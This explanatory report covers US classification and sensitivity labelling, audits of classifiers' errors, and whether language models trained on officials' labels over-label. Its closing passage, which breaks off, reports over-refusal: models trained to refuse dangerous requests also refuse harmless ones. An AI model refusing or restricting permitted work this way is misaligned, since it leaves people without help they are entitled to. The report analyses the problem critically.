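# Can language models label sensitive information reliably and say when they are unsure?

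## What is a sensitivity label, and what does assigning one involve?

A sensitivity label is a mark on a document or passage that specifies who may see it and how they must handle it. Governments label war plans and diplomatic reports, companies label contracts and payroll files, and both have begun to use language models for some of this work. The United States government's labelling rules are public and detailed, so they are a good guide to what a human or machine labeller must do.

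Take a cable, the State Department's word for a formal message between an embassy and Washington. This one is invented. It comes from the US embassy in a small kingdom, in February 2026, and has five paragraphs:

1. From 1 March the consular section will open at 8 a.m. instead of 9.
2. The trade ministry told the ambassador in confidence that the kingdom will settle for a smaller cut in the US steel tariff than it has demanded in public.
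3. A clerk in the minister's private office, who has secretly passed information to the embassy since 2019, says the cabinet approved this position last week.
4. The crown prince shows no interest in the talks and often misses cabinet meetings.
5. One of the embassy's drivers, whose passport number follows, will be on medical leave until April.

A careful labeller would leave paragraph 1 unrestricted, restrict paragraph 2, restrict paragraph 3 more tightly and for far longer, and protect paragraph 5 under separate rules. Paragraph 4 is harder to label.

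### Three levels and one test

President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for classified information. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees the system. In a March notice on the use of AI, ISOO (2026) confirmed that the order still governs classified information, including on AI systems.

The three levels depend on how much damage to national security one could reasonably expect from unauthorised disclosure. Information is Confidential if one could expect damage, Secret if one could expect serious damage, and Top Secret if one could expect "exceptionally grave damage". The order has no scale for distinguishing serious damage from ordinary damage. Damage includes harm to foreign relations as well as to defence, as the Department of State (2005) stressed in its own labelling instructions, so a disclosure that offends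 a royal family can count.

The government must also own, produce or control the information, which must fall into one of eight categories, including military operations, intelligence sources, foreign relations and material from foreign governments. The official who classifies it must be able to identify or describe the damage. Under the implementing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the official need not write the description down at the time, but must be able to supply it if someone later challenges the label. The reasoning behind a label may therefore be unrecorded, which makes it harder to learn the practice from old documents.

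Officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking or to save a person or an agency from embarrassment. Paragraph 4 is close to that limit. Officials may lawfully label it to protect relations with the kingdom, but not just to save the ambassador from embarrassment.

### Who decides and who copies

Original classification is a designated official's initial decision that information needs protection. Few people have the authority to make this decision. In ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), 19 agencies reported 1,661 such officials. Of these, 694 could classify information up to Top Secret, 963 up to Secret, and four only as Confidential. At the State Department, the Code of Federal Regulations extends the authority to chiefs of mission, so the ambassador could personally make the decision about paragraph 3.

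Nearly everyone else practises derivative classification, which means applying an existing decision to a new document. An analyst in Washington who summarises paragraph 2 in a briefing needs no special authority. The analyst copies the mark, names the cable as the source and keeps its expiry date, or the latest date if there are several sources. The analyst does not copy the stated reason for the original decision, so a reader of the briefing can see the level and its source but not why that level was chosen. Almost all labelling is derivative. For the 2016 fiscal year, Price (2017), in *National Archives*, relayed ISOO's totals of 39,240 original decisions and 55,206,368 derivative ones, or about 1,400 derivative decisions for each original one.

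If there is no source document, the labeller uses a classification guide, a written list of the classified items in a programme. The regulations require a guide to state precisely each element of information that needs protection, along with its level, the reason for classifying it, and a date or event for its release. An original classification authority approves the guide, so in effect the authority makes each decision once and thousands of people then look it up.

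Classification guides do not cover every item, though. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Security Information Classification Guide* (2024), an item missing from the guide is not necessarily unclassified. If it seems to meet the criteria for classification, staff must send it to the department's security office, and an original classification authority must decide. Until then, staff treat it as classified at its likely level and mark it "Pending Classification Review". This cautious default is in tension with the executive order's rule that the lower label applies when there is significant doubt.

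Labels attach to portions, usually paragraphs, as well as to whole documents. The writer puts (U), (C), (S) or (TS) in front of each portion, for Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The document as a whole then takes the level of its highest portion. If paragraph 3 of the cable is Secret, the cable is Secret, opening hours included, although anyone may still lift paragraph 1 out and use it freely. A document's overall mark consequently carries little information about most of its sentences. (It can also go the other way: harmless items can reveal something sensitive in combination, the compilation effect, and the whole then needs a higher label than any part.)

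### The same words, 25 years on

A classification also has an end date. The official first looks for a date or event within ten years, such as the signing of the trade agreement for paragraph 2. If there is none, the classification usually lasts ten years, and ordinarily no more than 25. Paragraph 3 is an exception because it could expose a human source, so it gets the code 50X1-HUM instead of a date and is protected for up to 75 years. Paragraph 3 combines what a source reported with the fact that this person reported it, which the State Department's 2005 guide treats separately. The information may lose its sensitivity within ten years, but the fact that this person reported it can stay dangerous for as long as the person lives.

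Records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically on 31 December of the year in which they turn 25, whatever the first official chose and whether or not anyone has reviewed them. For the cable, that means the end of 2051. An agency head can keep specific information classified under nine exemptions, including those for human sources, intelligence methods still in use, weapons of mass destruction, codes, active war plans and serious harm to relations with another government. The standard is stricter than for the original classification, because release must "clearly and demonstrably" be likely to have the effect the exemption describes. At 50 years, only two standing exemptions remain, for human sources and for the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Agencies can ask for further exemptions in extraordinary cases, and an interagency panel must approve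 keeping anything classified past 75 years.

In 2026, the ambassador asks whether releasing paragraph 2 could damage relations. In 2051, a reviewer has to ask whether releasing it would clearly cause serious harm to those relations, so the right label has very probably changed even though the text is the same.

### Labels outside the classified system

Paragraph 5 does not threaten national security, but the embassy cannot publish it because it gives a driver's passport number and medical leave. Such details are controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. Payroll data, health records and companies' proprietary data are typical examples. DoD's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026 Information Security*, a Defense Department training course, teaches staff to apply the mark only to information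 in a category that the department's registry lists, so the labeller does not weigh damage. Agencies have been slow to adopt the scheme. About half had a finished policy by the end of the 2024 fiscal year, and in a September notice ISOO (2026) repeated that every agency must run a programme.

The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to federal records and lists nine exemptions under which an agency may withhold a record or a passage. The exemptions cover properly classified information, personal privacy, trade secrets, internal deliberation and some law enforcement material, among other things. A CUI mark is not itself an exemption. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* reported that the Defense Department asked Congress in July 2026 for the authority to withhold CUI.

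Companies write their own schemes, often with labels like "public", "internal" and "confidential". The last label causes some confusion because the US government also uses it, for the lowest of its three classified levels, which is defined by a legal test. In a company, it may cover anything from a merger plan to a supplier's price list, and the company's policy sets the test, usually based on some mix of contracts, privacy law and commercial harm.

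### Finding, matching, predicting

All of these schemes require the labeller to find the passage that matters, match it to a rule, and predict what would happen if outsiders read it. People who do this for a living probably do not notice that these are separate tasks. The separation matters a good deal for a machine, because the text contains much more of the information needed for some of these tasks than for others.

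You can find most sensitive information by reading the text. A passport number is recognizable by its format, and paragraph 3 describes a secret informant in plain words. But the text can leave out facts you need. "A clerk in the minister's private office" identifies a person if the office has one clerk, but hardly does if it has forty.

To match a passage to a rule, a labeller needs both the text and the rule, and sometimes a fact that neither contains. Paragraph 2 mentions that the ministry spoke in confidence, but another cable might omit this because everyone at the embassy knew it. The rule can also be unavailable. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) described the State Department's guide as the primary authority for the department's documents, but noted that the guide was Confidential and kept on a classified website. A person or model without access to that network would have had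 to label documents without the guide.

Harm cannot be predicted from the text alone. The State Department's guide gives an example close to paragraph 4. It allowed staff to classify negative reporting about a country's royal family if release would harm relations, but warned that some European publics would not mind remarks that elsewhere give deep offence or even break the law. Whether the sentence about the crown prince is damaging therefore depends on the kingdom. A language model has general information about how monarchies take criticism, but someone would have to tell it how the talks stood that week or how the palace reacted to the last leak. Finding the information through a web search would not settle the matter either, because under the executive order a leak does not declassify what it exposed.

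Much of the system exists to spare ordinary labellers this third task. The order presumes that disclosing foreign government information causes damage, so paragraph 2 meets the harm test simply by matching that category, and the labeller only has to judge the level. A precise guide also spares labellers from predicting harm on the subject it covers, because the authority who approved it has already made the prediction. With such a guide, derivative classification consists of finding and matching, which a good reader of text, including a language model, could plausibly do well.

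ISOO examined nine guides from three agencies in the 2024 fiscal year and found all but one deficient in some respect. Two did not give the level for each element of information. Three lacked specific reasons or had so little authority that they left the decision to the user. When a guide has those faults, the person or model using it has to predict the answer instead of looking it up. Nine guides are a small sample, though, for judging how often labellers have an adequate one.

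### Counting the errors

A labeller can make two kinds of error. Over-labelling is giving information a more restrictive label than the rules justify, such as marking the consular opening hours Secret. For national security information, this is usually called overclassification. Under-labelling is giving information a less restrictive label than the rules require, such as sending out paragraph 3 as Unclassified.

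Either is easier to measure if we reduce the labels to sensitive and harmless and count paragraphs. Suppose a model labels 10,000 paragraphs, of which 200 are truly sensitive. These numbers are made up, but it is realistic for most paragraphs in a collection to be harmless.

| | Truly sensitive | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's label: sensitive | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Model's label: harmless | 40 | 9,640 | 9,680 |
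| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of sensitive items in the whole collection, here 200 in 10,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of sensitive items that the labeller marks as sensitive, here 160 of 200, or 80%. Low recall means under-labelling. Precision is the share of items marked sensitive that truly are, here 160 of 320, or 50%. Low precision means over-labelling.

Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is (160 + 9,640) / 10,000, or 98%. A program that labels every paragraph "harmless" also scores 98%, because 9,800 of the 10,000 paragraphs are harmless. Its recall is zero, so it would release the clerk's identity along with everything else, but accuracy alone doesn't distinguish it from a model that catches four in five sensitive paragraphs.

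Precision has a trap of its own, because it moves with the base rate. Write r for recall, b for the base rate and f for the share of harmless items that the model wrongly marks (160 of 9,800, about 1.6%). Then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

At a base rate of 2% this gives the 50% above. On a test set that is half sensitive, the same model, with the same r and f, has a precision of 98%. Researchers often build balanced test sets because sensitive examples are scarce, but precision measured on such a set will not hold in an archive where one paragraph in fifty is sensitive.

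Portion marking makes over-labelling worse for whole documents, because one paragraph marked classified makes the whole document classified. If a model wrongly marks 1.6% of harmless paragraphs as classified, and its mistakes are independent, about 28% of entirely harmless twenty-paragraph documents will be marked classified.

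## How often do human classifiers get it wrong?

Measuring the precision and recall of human classifiers would require better-informed judges to relabel a random sample of classified and unclassified documents. The published audits of US classification are narrower. Most start from documents already marked classified, and most check the form of the marking more closely than the decision to classify.

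### Records taken back from the archive

The most quoted figure comes from the National Archives. Starting in 1999, agencies re-reviewed records already open to the public, looking for secrets that earlier reviewers had missed, and had at least 25,315 records withdrawn. For the Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006), a team re-examined 1,353 of the withdrawn records.

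The team called a withdrawal appropriate if some of the information in the record clearly met the standard for continued classification. It called a withdrawal inappropriate if clearly none of the information did, or if the agency had reclassified the record without following the proper procedure. Cases in between were "questionable", such as those where the guide was too vague to decide. The team found 64% of the withdrawals appropriate, 12% questionable and 24% inappropriate.

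J. William Leonard, then director of ISOO, wrote in a message attached to the audit that trained classifiers with the latest guides "got it clearly right only 64% of the time". This figure is what remains of the sample after subtracting the 24% and the 12%, so it counts every questionable record against the classifiers. People often repeat it as if it were a separate finding.

The results varied a great deal between the agencies' efforts:

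| Who re-reviewed the records | Withdrawn | Sampled | Appropriate | Questionable | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| National Archives, Kennedy Library | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, files partly available online | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), Eisenhower Library | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

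The overall percentages depend heavily on how ISOO put the sample together. The Air Force accounted for 70% of all withdrawals but only 30% of the sample, while FEMA accounted for about half a percent of withdrawals and 10% of the sample. Weighting each result by the number of records withdrawn in that effort gives roughly 71% appropriate, 17% questionable and 12% inappropriate, which halves the share of clear errors.

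FEMA's error was also procedural. It had properly declassified its information in all 134 records in 1994, then reclassified it in 2002, when the rules banned doing so. ISOO therefore counted all 134 as inappropriate, "even if they might have met the standards for classification". Procedural errors like this make up about half of the 24%.

Some of the rest were deliberate. The CIA withdrew unclassified records from the State Department files to disguise which of the others were sensitive. Its reviewers had proposed releasing 32% of the first batch in full, but the agency withheld the entire batch, along with a roughly equal number of unclassified records.

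But the test was lenient, because one sensitive detail was enough for the withdrawal of a whole record to count as appropriate. In the files that were partly online, about 45% of the records that passed did so only because a CIA official's name was on the list of people who had received a copy. In nearly all of these cases, the name was one of the same two, and the CIA had already declassified one of those names, though perhaps in another context.

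The audit's sample can't represent classification across the government, although *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant*, a post from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in effect treated it that way. Apart from the records that the CIA withdrew as a disguise, the sample consisted of records that a reviewer had picked out as possibly sensitive, so the audit measures something close to precision, which changes with the base rate. These records were also old, some from the 1940s, and already public. An analyst who marks a new briefing works with a very different mix of material.

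### Wrong marks and wrong decisions

A label can give the wrong classification level, or it can be filled in incorrectly. The embassy in the invented cable would make the first mistake if it marked its consular opening hours Secret, even if it filled in the classifier, source and expiry date correctly. It would make the second if it rightly marked the paragraph about the clerk Secret but forgot the code for human sources.

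For *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), staff at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, read 111 recently classified documents from five offices in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. They found at least one marking error in 93 documents (84%), though GAO's summary of the same report gives the count as 92. There were 213 errors in all. The writer had not properly identified the sources in 42% of the documents, and the declassification instructions were wrong in 25%.

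GAO questioned the classification decision itself in 29 documents (26%). Its most common question was whether all the information marked as classified met the criteria (16 cases), followed by why similar information in the same document was treated differently (10 cases). In five cases, the stated reason for classification did not seem to match the contents.

GAO asked the offices to respond to its questions, and their replies help show which of its doubts were justified. Three offices replied about 17 of the 29 documents, and the other two never replied about the remaining 12. In 13 of the 17, GAO had doubted that all the information marked Confidential or Secret needed to be classified. The offices conceded that the information in five of these 13 was unclassified and that a sixth document should drop from Secret to Confidential. They gave no opinion on three others.

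In total, the offices admitted six errors of judgement in 111 documents, or about 5%, while the auditors had suspected errors in 26%. The auditors may also have missed some errors because they lacked the offices' knowledge. GAO did not choose the sample at random and warned that the results could not be generalised to the whole department.

Later reviews found many marking errors but reported much less about judgement. The DoD Inspector General's *DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2013) found "classification discrepancies", such as faulty markings or citations of authority, in 70% of the documents reviewed. Every e-mail reviewed had at least one error in marking or classification. FAS's *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* objected that the inspector general had studied how officials classify, not what they classify or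 why. That objection seems fair, because a 70% discrepancy rate is compatible with almost any rate of over-labelling.

The Justice Department's inspector general sampled 141 documents in the same year and counted 357 marking errors, about 2.5 per document, Courthouse News reported. The most common faults were again in the lines that give the classifier, the source and the declassification instructions. The inspector general "did not find indications of widespread misclassification", but did find some cases. An FBI official had classified a terrorist watch list that was supposed to be public, out of habit from a previous job at an intelligence agency. Another official had classified references to unclassified laws, fearing they would expose the nature of a secret programme. The inspector general's office listed the limited distribution of automated marking tools among the causes of error in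 its press release (DOJ OIG, 2013).

The latest official figures are from ISOO's report on the 2024 fiscal year. Its inspectors reviewed 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34%. The most common problem was citing "multiple sources" without listing them. The inspectors check whether documents are over- or under-classified, but the report doesn't give the number of documents at the wrong level. The drop from GAO's 84% to 34% doesn't show that classifiers have improved, because the agencies and methods were different. Four of the five agencies mainly used other agencies' classified information, and one agency had reported creating hundreds of classified documents that were mostly e-mail replies and forwards.

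Auditors concentrate on markings partly because marking errors are easier to check than decisions to classify. Anyone with the rules can see that a source line is missing. To decide whether disclosure would cause damage, an auditor needs to know the subject and the circumstances, and the official who classified the information may never have written down the reasoning. FAS pointed out that there is also no agreed definition of overclassification to audit against. According to DOJ OIG, the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required inspectors general to assess whether agencies were following classification rules and to identify practices that might lead to misclassification. Neither task requires an estimate of how much information is wrongly classified.

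Marking errors still matter, because a wrong expiry date can keep a paragraph secret for years too long, and a missing portion mark can leave readers unable to tell which paragraphs are harmless. But a language model could fill in every source line correctly and still classify harmless information such as opening hours, so improving on these audits' headline figures would not show that it had better judgement than an official.

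Another problem is that auditors do not always choose the documents they review. GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information*, a companion report on the Energy Department, described inspection teams that could choose documents freely at some sites but at others saw only collections that site officials had preselected. The teams did not disclose in their reports which method they had used.

### When someone objects

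Appeals do test classifiers' judgement. A member of the public can ask an agency to declassify a document, appeal within the agency if it refuses, and then take the case to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. The panel's members represent the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor, so they can assess the damage from disclosure in a way that an outside auditor cannot.

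In the 2024 fiscal year the panel decided 14 of these appeals, covering 33 documents. According to ISOO, it released 20 in full and six in part, and upheld the agency on seven. The panel therefore overruled the agency at least partly on 26 of 33 documents, or 79%. The documents released in full contained only 140 of the 436 pages, while those released in part contained 258 and those kept secret contained 38.

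These figures are not error rates for ordinary classification, because requesters choose which documents to appeal and only persistent requesters reach the panel. The panel also judges whether a document still needs protection. One appeal concerned records about American involvement in Laos in 1961, which may well have been properly classified at the time. The panel could release them without finding that the official who first classified them had made a mistake, though it did find that the agency was wrong to keep withholding them.

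The panel is also a slow check, with about 1,200 appeals pending. That year it received 34 appeals, decided 14 and closed 44 on administrative grounds, which reduced the backlog by 24. At that pace, clearing it would take about 50 years.

Agencies also decide challenges themselves, sometimes to their own labels. *Testimony of Scott Amey about the Burdens of Overclassification and Government Secrecy* cites ISOO's figures for the 2015 fiscal year, when agencies overturned 411 of 814 challenged classifications in whole or in part. Amey, the general counsel of a watchdog group, suggested that this 50% might give a rough idea of the problem throughout the system. But people challenge labels that look wrong to them, and agencies were reporting tens of millions of classification decisions a year, so we can infer little from this rate about the labels nobody challenged.

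### Half, or nine tenths?

Critics of government secrecy often claim that between 50% and 90% of classified material is overclassified. The lower figure comes from a 2004 congressional hearing, where the Defense Department's deputy under secretary for counterintelligence and security said that perhaps 50% of information was overclassified. GAO noted that this estimate included information classified at too high a level, such as Top Secret instead of Secret. It therefore did not mean that half of all classified information could be public, although people tend to interpret it that way.

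The 90% figure is usually credited to Rodney McDaniel, executive secretary of the National Security Council under President Reagan, who estimated that only about 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets. Both estimates deserve some weight because they came from senior officials who had handled a great deal of classified material, but neither came from a sample of documents that others could check.

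The audits do not confirm either figure. GAO questioned 26% of the documents it reviewed, and ISOO found 24% of its sample clearly inappropriate and 12% questionable. The rates of 50% and above come from challenges and appeals, which select for doubtful cases. The audits do not refute the 50% estimate either, because the official was using a wider definition of over-labelling. ISOO passed a record if any of it was still sensitive, so a ten-page document with one secret sentence counted as correct, even if the other pages were needlessly restricted. An audit that checked every paragraph and its classification level could find far more over-labelling.

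A reasonable reading of the evidence is that over-labelling is common, but nobody has measured it well enough to say whether it affects 10% or 50% of classified material. An estimate of 90% has much less support.

### Nobody knows how many decisions there are

Even with a reliable error rate, we would not know how many labels are wrong, because the number of decisions is itself an estimate. ISOO reported 55,206,368 derivative decisions for 2016, but agencies typically produced such figures by counting for two weeks in each quarter and multiplying by 6.5 to cover the year.

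Agencies did not all count the same things. GAO found that the National Security Agency's estimate fell from 12.5 million decisions in fiscal year 2002 to only seven decisions in 2003. Officials explained that they had stopped counting e-mails. The Defense Intelligence Agency surveyed four of its eight directorates, chosen at random, while the Navy multiplied each of its counts by 429 to allow for the units it had left out. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, reported more than six million derivative decisions over five years and no original ones.

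The State Department's inspector general found similar gaps in 2016. FAS reported that the department's count had missed classified documents created in the Office of the Secretary. ISOO's acting director, William Cira, replied that an actual count was "not feasible" and that agencies had at least used the same method for a long time. If so, the totals might show a rough trend. Reported original decisions fell from 258,633 in 2005 to 53,425 in 2015, a large enough drop that some of it may be real. But a single agency's decision about e-mail could change the derivative total by millions.

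ISOO stopped publishing the totals because the agencies' data were so poor and inconsistent, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September 2026). It puts the last published totals, for fiscal year 2017, at 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones.

### Secrets that nobody marked

The best evidence of under-labelling comes from the same 2006 audit. The 64% of sampled records that clearly needed classification had all been on open shelves because earlier reviewers had released them. Most of those reviewers had failed to recognise another agency's secrets, but some of the Air Force's own reviewers had also missed the intelligence sources and methods in the records.

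To turn this into a rate, we need to know how much the reviewers had released correctly, and the Kennedy Library gives some idea. In 2002 a team of experienced reviewers from the National Archives quickly went through nearly 200,000 pages there and flagged 405 documents. According to ISOO, the agencies responsible for the information later cleared 319 of these completely. They found 62 partly classified and 18 wholly classified, and had not decided on six. That is 80 wrongly released documents, or about one for every 2,500 pages, plus any that the team overlooked. It also means that about four in five of the team's decided flags were false alarms. (ISOO's auditors judged 98% of their own Kennedy sample appropriate. That is hard to square with the agencies' decisions, unless the sample came mostly from records that were still withheld.)

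At a rate of one missed document per 2,500 pages, an auditor could read unclassified files for days and find nothing. Most auditors don't check those files. GAO, the Justice Department's inspector general and ISOO's inspectors all sampled documents marked as classified, so they could catch a Secret paragraph marked Confidential, but not a Secret paragraph in a document with no classification mark. Appeals are also unlikely to reveal these errors, because people appeal when an agency refuses to release something and have no reason to when it releases too much.

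Agencies that discover a mistake also have a reason to keep quiet about it. The Information Security Oversight Office warned that pulling a record from public view can worsen the damage by drawing attention to the record. The Air Force's agreement with the National Archives to look for such records was classified Secret.

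## Why do officials over-label, and would a model do the same?

The usual explanation for over-labelling is that officials have more to fear from releasing too much than from releasing too little. Goitein and Shapiro (2011) gave a fuller explanation in *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. They argued that many incentives push officials towards a higher label and almost none push them towards a lower one. Their evidence is documented cases and insiders' recollections, which show that each incentive exists but not how much over-labelling it causes.

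### What pushes labels up

An official who lets a secret out may face criminal, civil or internal penalties. The rules also allow officials to be suspended or dismissed for overclassifying, even through negligence, but as far as Goitein and Shapiro could tell, no classifier had ever lost a job or classification authority for it. A Defense Department committee described the same imbalance in 1956. In The Bulwark's *The Practical Perils of Overclassification*, a former intelligence officer recalled disciplining subordinates for mishandling classified documents, even by accident, but never for overclassifying them.

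Agencies that do not look for over-labelling can hardly punish it. ISOO visited 18 agencies in the 2005 fiscal year and found that seven had no self-inspection programme and another seven had one that never reviewed any documents. Colleagues also rarely object. In the 2010 fiscal year, people with authorised access to classified information brought 722 formal challenges, compared with nearly 77 million classification decisions.

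Marking a document is also easy. Some classified computer systems preselect a default level in a drop-down menu, and a derivative classifier could cite an entire guide, sometimes hundreds of pages long, without identifying the relevant item. In an extreme case, someone stamped the first Justice Department memo authorising waterboarding "Top Secret" without following any of the other procedures. According to Goitein and Shapiro, the stamp kept the details of the interrogation programme from Congress and the public for years.

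Deciding that a document is harmless takes longer than classifying it, because someone has to read it and think about what could go wrong. Former officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, who had worked under tight deadlines, admitted to classifying nearly everything they wrote before a decision.

A high label can also get a document read. One general told a secrecy expert that he only read things marked Top Secret. A retired intelligence official noticed that unclassified papers went to the bottom of the pile, and that their authors lost standing as a result. New staff learn from their colleagues that classifying by default is acceptable, so the habit can continue after the original reason for it is gone.

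Secrecy also gives agencies an advantage over each other. Former intelligence officers told the *Washington Post* that the CIA had moved some of its information to a higher level so that staff at the National Counterterrorism Center could not see it. When the FBI was wiretapping Martin Luther King Jr., an official marked a memo Top Secret to make a leak to King less likely. The official worried that even the Attorney General might confront King with the material, and that the FBI would then lose its source. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, wrote on the memo that the Attorney General did not need a copy.

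Some officials also over-label because they have something to hide. In 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission gave instructions to classify as Secret any document about experiments on humans that might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The current executive order forbids this, but the ban depends on the classifier's intent, and a classifier can nearly always think of a national security reason afterwards.

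### The case for caution

Some of this caution may be rational. An agency can release a withheld paragraph later, but it can't take back one that an adversary has read. The labeller also doesn't know what information the adversary already has. In the invented cable, a security service with a list of who knew about the decision could use the seemingly harmless date of the cabinet meeting to narrow the search for the clerk. Goitein and Shapiro acknowledged that officials may have to imagine a range of scenarios and judge how likely each is, and that no official wants to have released the fact that led to an attack.

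Withholding information can also do permanent harm. The 9/11 Commission found that overclassification had hindered information sharing before the September 2001 attacks, which made it harder for the government to piece together what it knew.

Caution also doesn't justify labels that protect nothing. The former officer in The Bulwark described operations centres in Baghdad whose maps were technically classified because they showed the military's names for the city's roads, although journalists and Iraqis knew the most notorious of those names. Details of firefights were "secret" even when reporters had been riding in the vehicles. The case for caution seems strongest for information like the clerk's identity, where one more detail could get someone killed, and much weaker for documents that an official marked by default without considering any harm.

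### Attempts to change the incentives

The best-documented reform was at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces maps and analyses satellite imagery. According to Government Executive's *This Agency’s Declassification Work Could Be a Model for Others* (2023), the agency's images were reaching soldiers too late, or with labels too high to share with the allies fighting alongside them. The agency had 65 classification guides, many inherited from its predecessor, and their instructions were often vague or contradictory.

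In its final report on the reform, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (2017) said it had merged 37 of these guides into one. It kept 29 guides for specially restricted programmes, although later accounts often say it merged all 65. More than 30 people spent over 2,000 hours on the work. They removed 2,525 entries and kept or added 558.

For each classified entry, the new guide gives short statements of the information's value, the damage that disclosure could do, and how to discuss the subject in unclassified terms. An entry covering paragraph 2 of the cable might say that the embassy learned the kingdom's negotiating position, that the ministry would stop confiding in the ambassador if this came out, and that staff may write "the two governments discussed steel tariffs". Mark Bradley, then the director of ISOO, told the Federation of American Scientists that the unclassified wording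 alone could help reduce overclassification. The agency also promised to answer appeals within 30 days and to revise the guide in response to them at least five times a year.

It is less clear how much secrecy this removed. The agency downgraded 45 entries and did not shorten the classification period of any. It described the 2,525 deletions as removing redundancy, so the guide probably became much easier to search but kept nearly as much information secret. The agency's report counts guide entries and gives no error rate for analysts' labels before or after the change.

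The reform lasted. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes the guide as a searchable online tool that the agency was still improving in 2025. But Bradley doubted that the reform would transfer easily to the CIA or the Defense Intelligence Agency, which are less centralised, and thought NGA's unusually strong need to share its work had driven the change.

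Government-wide reviews have mostly reduced the number of classification guides. According to Price (2012), *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Report on Classification Guidance Reviews*, the first review cancelled or consolidated 869 of 3,103 guides. The next cancelled 221 of 2,865, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Neither figure shows whether the remaining guides are any narrower.

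One agency in Afghanistan evaluated its deployed staff on whether they wrote reports at the lowest possible classification level. The officer in The Bulwark called this "the perfect incentive" and began writing reports that allies could read. This is one person's account, but the policy is the only one of these reforms that rewarded people for choosing a lower label.

### What a model learns from people

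Some officials over-label documents because they fear losing their clearance, want to impress a general, lack the time to read properly, or want to protect their careers by hiding an embarrassing memo. A language model doesn't have these motives and can read a harmless document properly in seconds, but it can still learn to over-label from those officials' labels.

Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, trained and tested models on 16,000 US diplomatic cables from WikiLeaks. They treated the officials' markings as correct and called the collection "uniquely reliable". Suppose officials marked 1,000 cables as sensitive, but 200 were harmless. A model that copied every marking would score 100% for recall despite repeating all 200 mistakes, while one that corrected just those mistakes would score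 80%. A developer comparing these scores would probably choose the less accurate model.

Training has the same effect, because each time the model labels one of the 200 as harmless, the training process corrects it towards "sensitive". A model might average out some of the officials' mistakes if they were random, but over-labelling tends to follow patterns, which models are good at learning. A model trained on files that followed the Atomic Energy Commission's instruction would learn to treat the prospect of a lawsuit as a sign that a file is secret.

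Training documents can add a bias toward over-labeling even when every label is correct. Zainab and colleagues built their collection so that 52% of the cables were sensitive. Suppose a model trained on this mixture correctly gives a cable a 90% chance of being sensitive. In an archive where only 2% of documents are sensitive, the same evidence would justify a probability of about 14%. Unless someone adjusts for the difference, the model will label too many documents in that archive as sensitive.

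A model could also over-label because of the guides it follows. A vague guide causes the same problem for a model as for an analyst, and if two guides conflict, a programmer may well tell the model to apply the stricter one. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a nonprofit whose study of NGA was covered by *Government Executive*, said the hope of automating classification review was "less than zero" unless the government drastically reduced the number of vague and contradictory guides. This is partly why the NGA reform matters for machines. The National Archives' *PIDB Executive Session held on October 16, 2024* (2024) described the single machine-readable guide as preparation for automation.

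Requiring written justifications may restrain a model less than it restrains an official. An official has to spend time writing a damage statement, which somewhat discourages classifying without thinking. A model can produce one for any label almost instantly, and Larooij and Graus (2026) warned in *To Redact, or not to Redact?* that such explanations are plausible "but not necessarily correct". The explanations would still give a reviewer something to check.

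### Rewarding recall

Developers build the official's fear of disclosure into their standard for a good model. Zainab and colleagues wrote that missing a sensitive document is substantially worse than a false alarm, so they tracked recall. In a follow-up paper, *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026), Zainab, Khan and colleagues raised recall from 86.7% to 93.5%.

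The published scores imply that the new system caught roughly 580 more of the 8,387 sensitive cables and wrongly marked about 230 more of the 7,613 harmless ones. This looks like a good trade only because the collection has nearly as many harmless cables as sensitive ones. If 200 of 10,000 documents were sensitive and the error rates stayed the same, the new system would find about 14 more sensitive documents and wrongly mark about 300 more harmless ones.

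Larooij and Graus made the preference for recall part of their main score. They asked models which sentences in Clinton White House documents fell under the Freedom of Information Act's protection for internal deliberation, and ranked the results by recall and by a measure called F2, which gives recall more weight than precision. With P for precision and R for recall,

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R).

Annotators had marked 29% of the sentences as deliberative. A program that marked every sentence, and so withheld everything, would have a precision of 0.29, a recall of 1 and an F2 of about 0.67. That F2 is higher than half of the 16 combinations of model and prompt that Larooij and Graus tested. They also reported precision, so a reader could catch this, but a team that picked the highest F2 could easily choose a model that heavily over-labels. The models did not all err in the same direction. With the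 plainest prompt, Qwen missed more than half of the deliberative sentences, while Gemini caught most of them but also wrongly marked many others.

### Does safety training raise labels?

Training language models to refuse dangerous requests also makes them refuse some harmless ones, a fault known as over-refusal. If a model reacts to alarming words instead of the meaning of a text, it might label the lunch hours at a weapons laboratory as secret.

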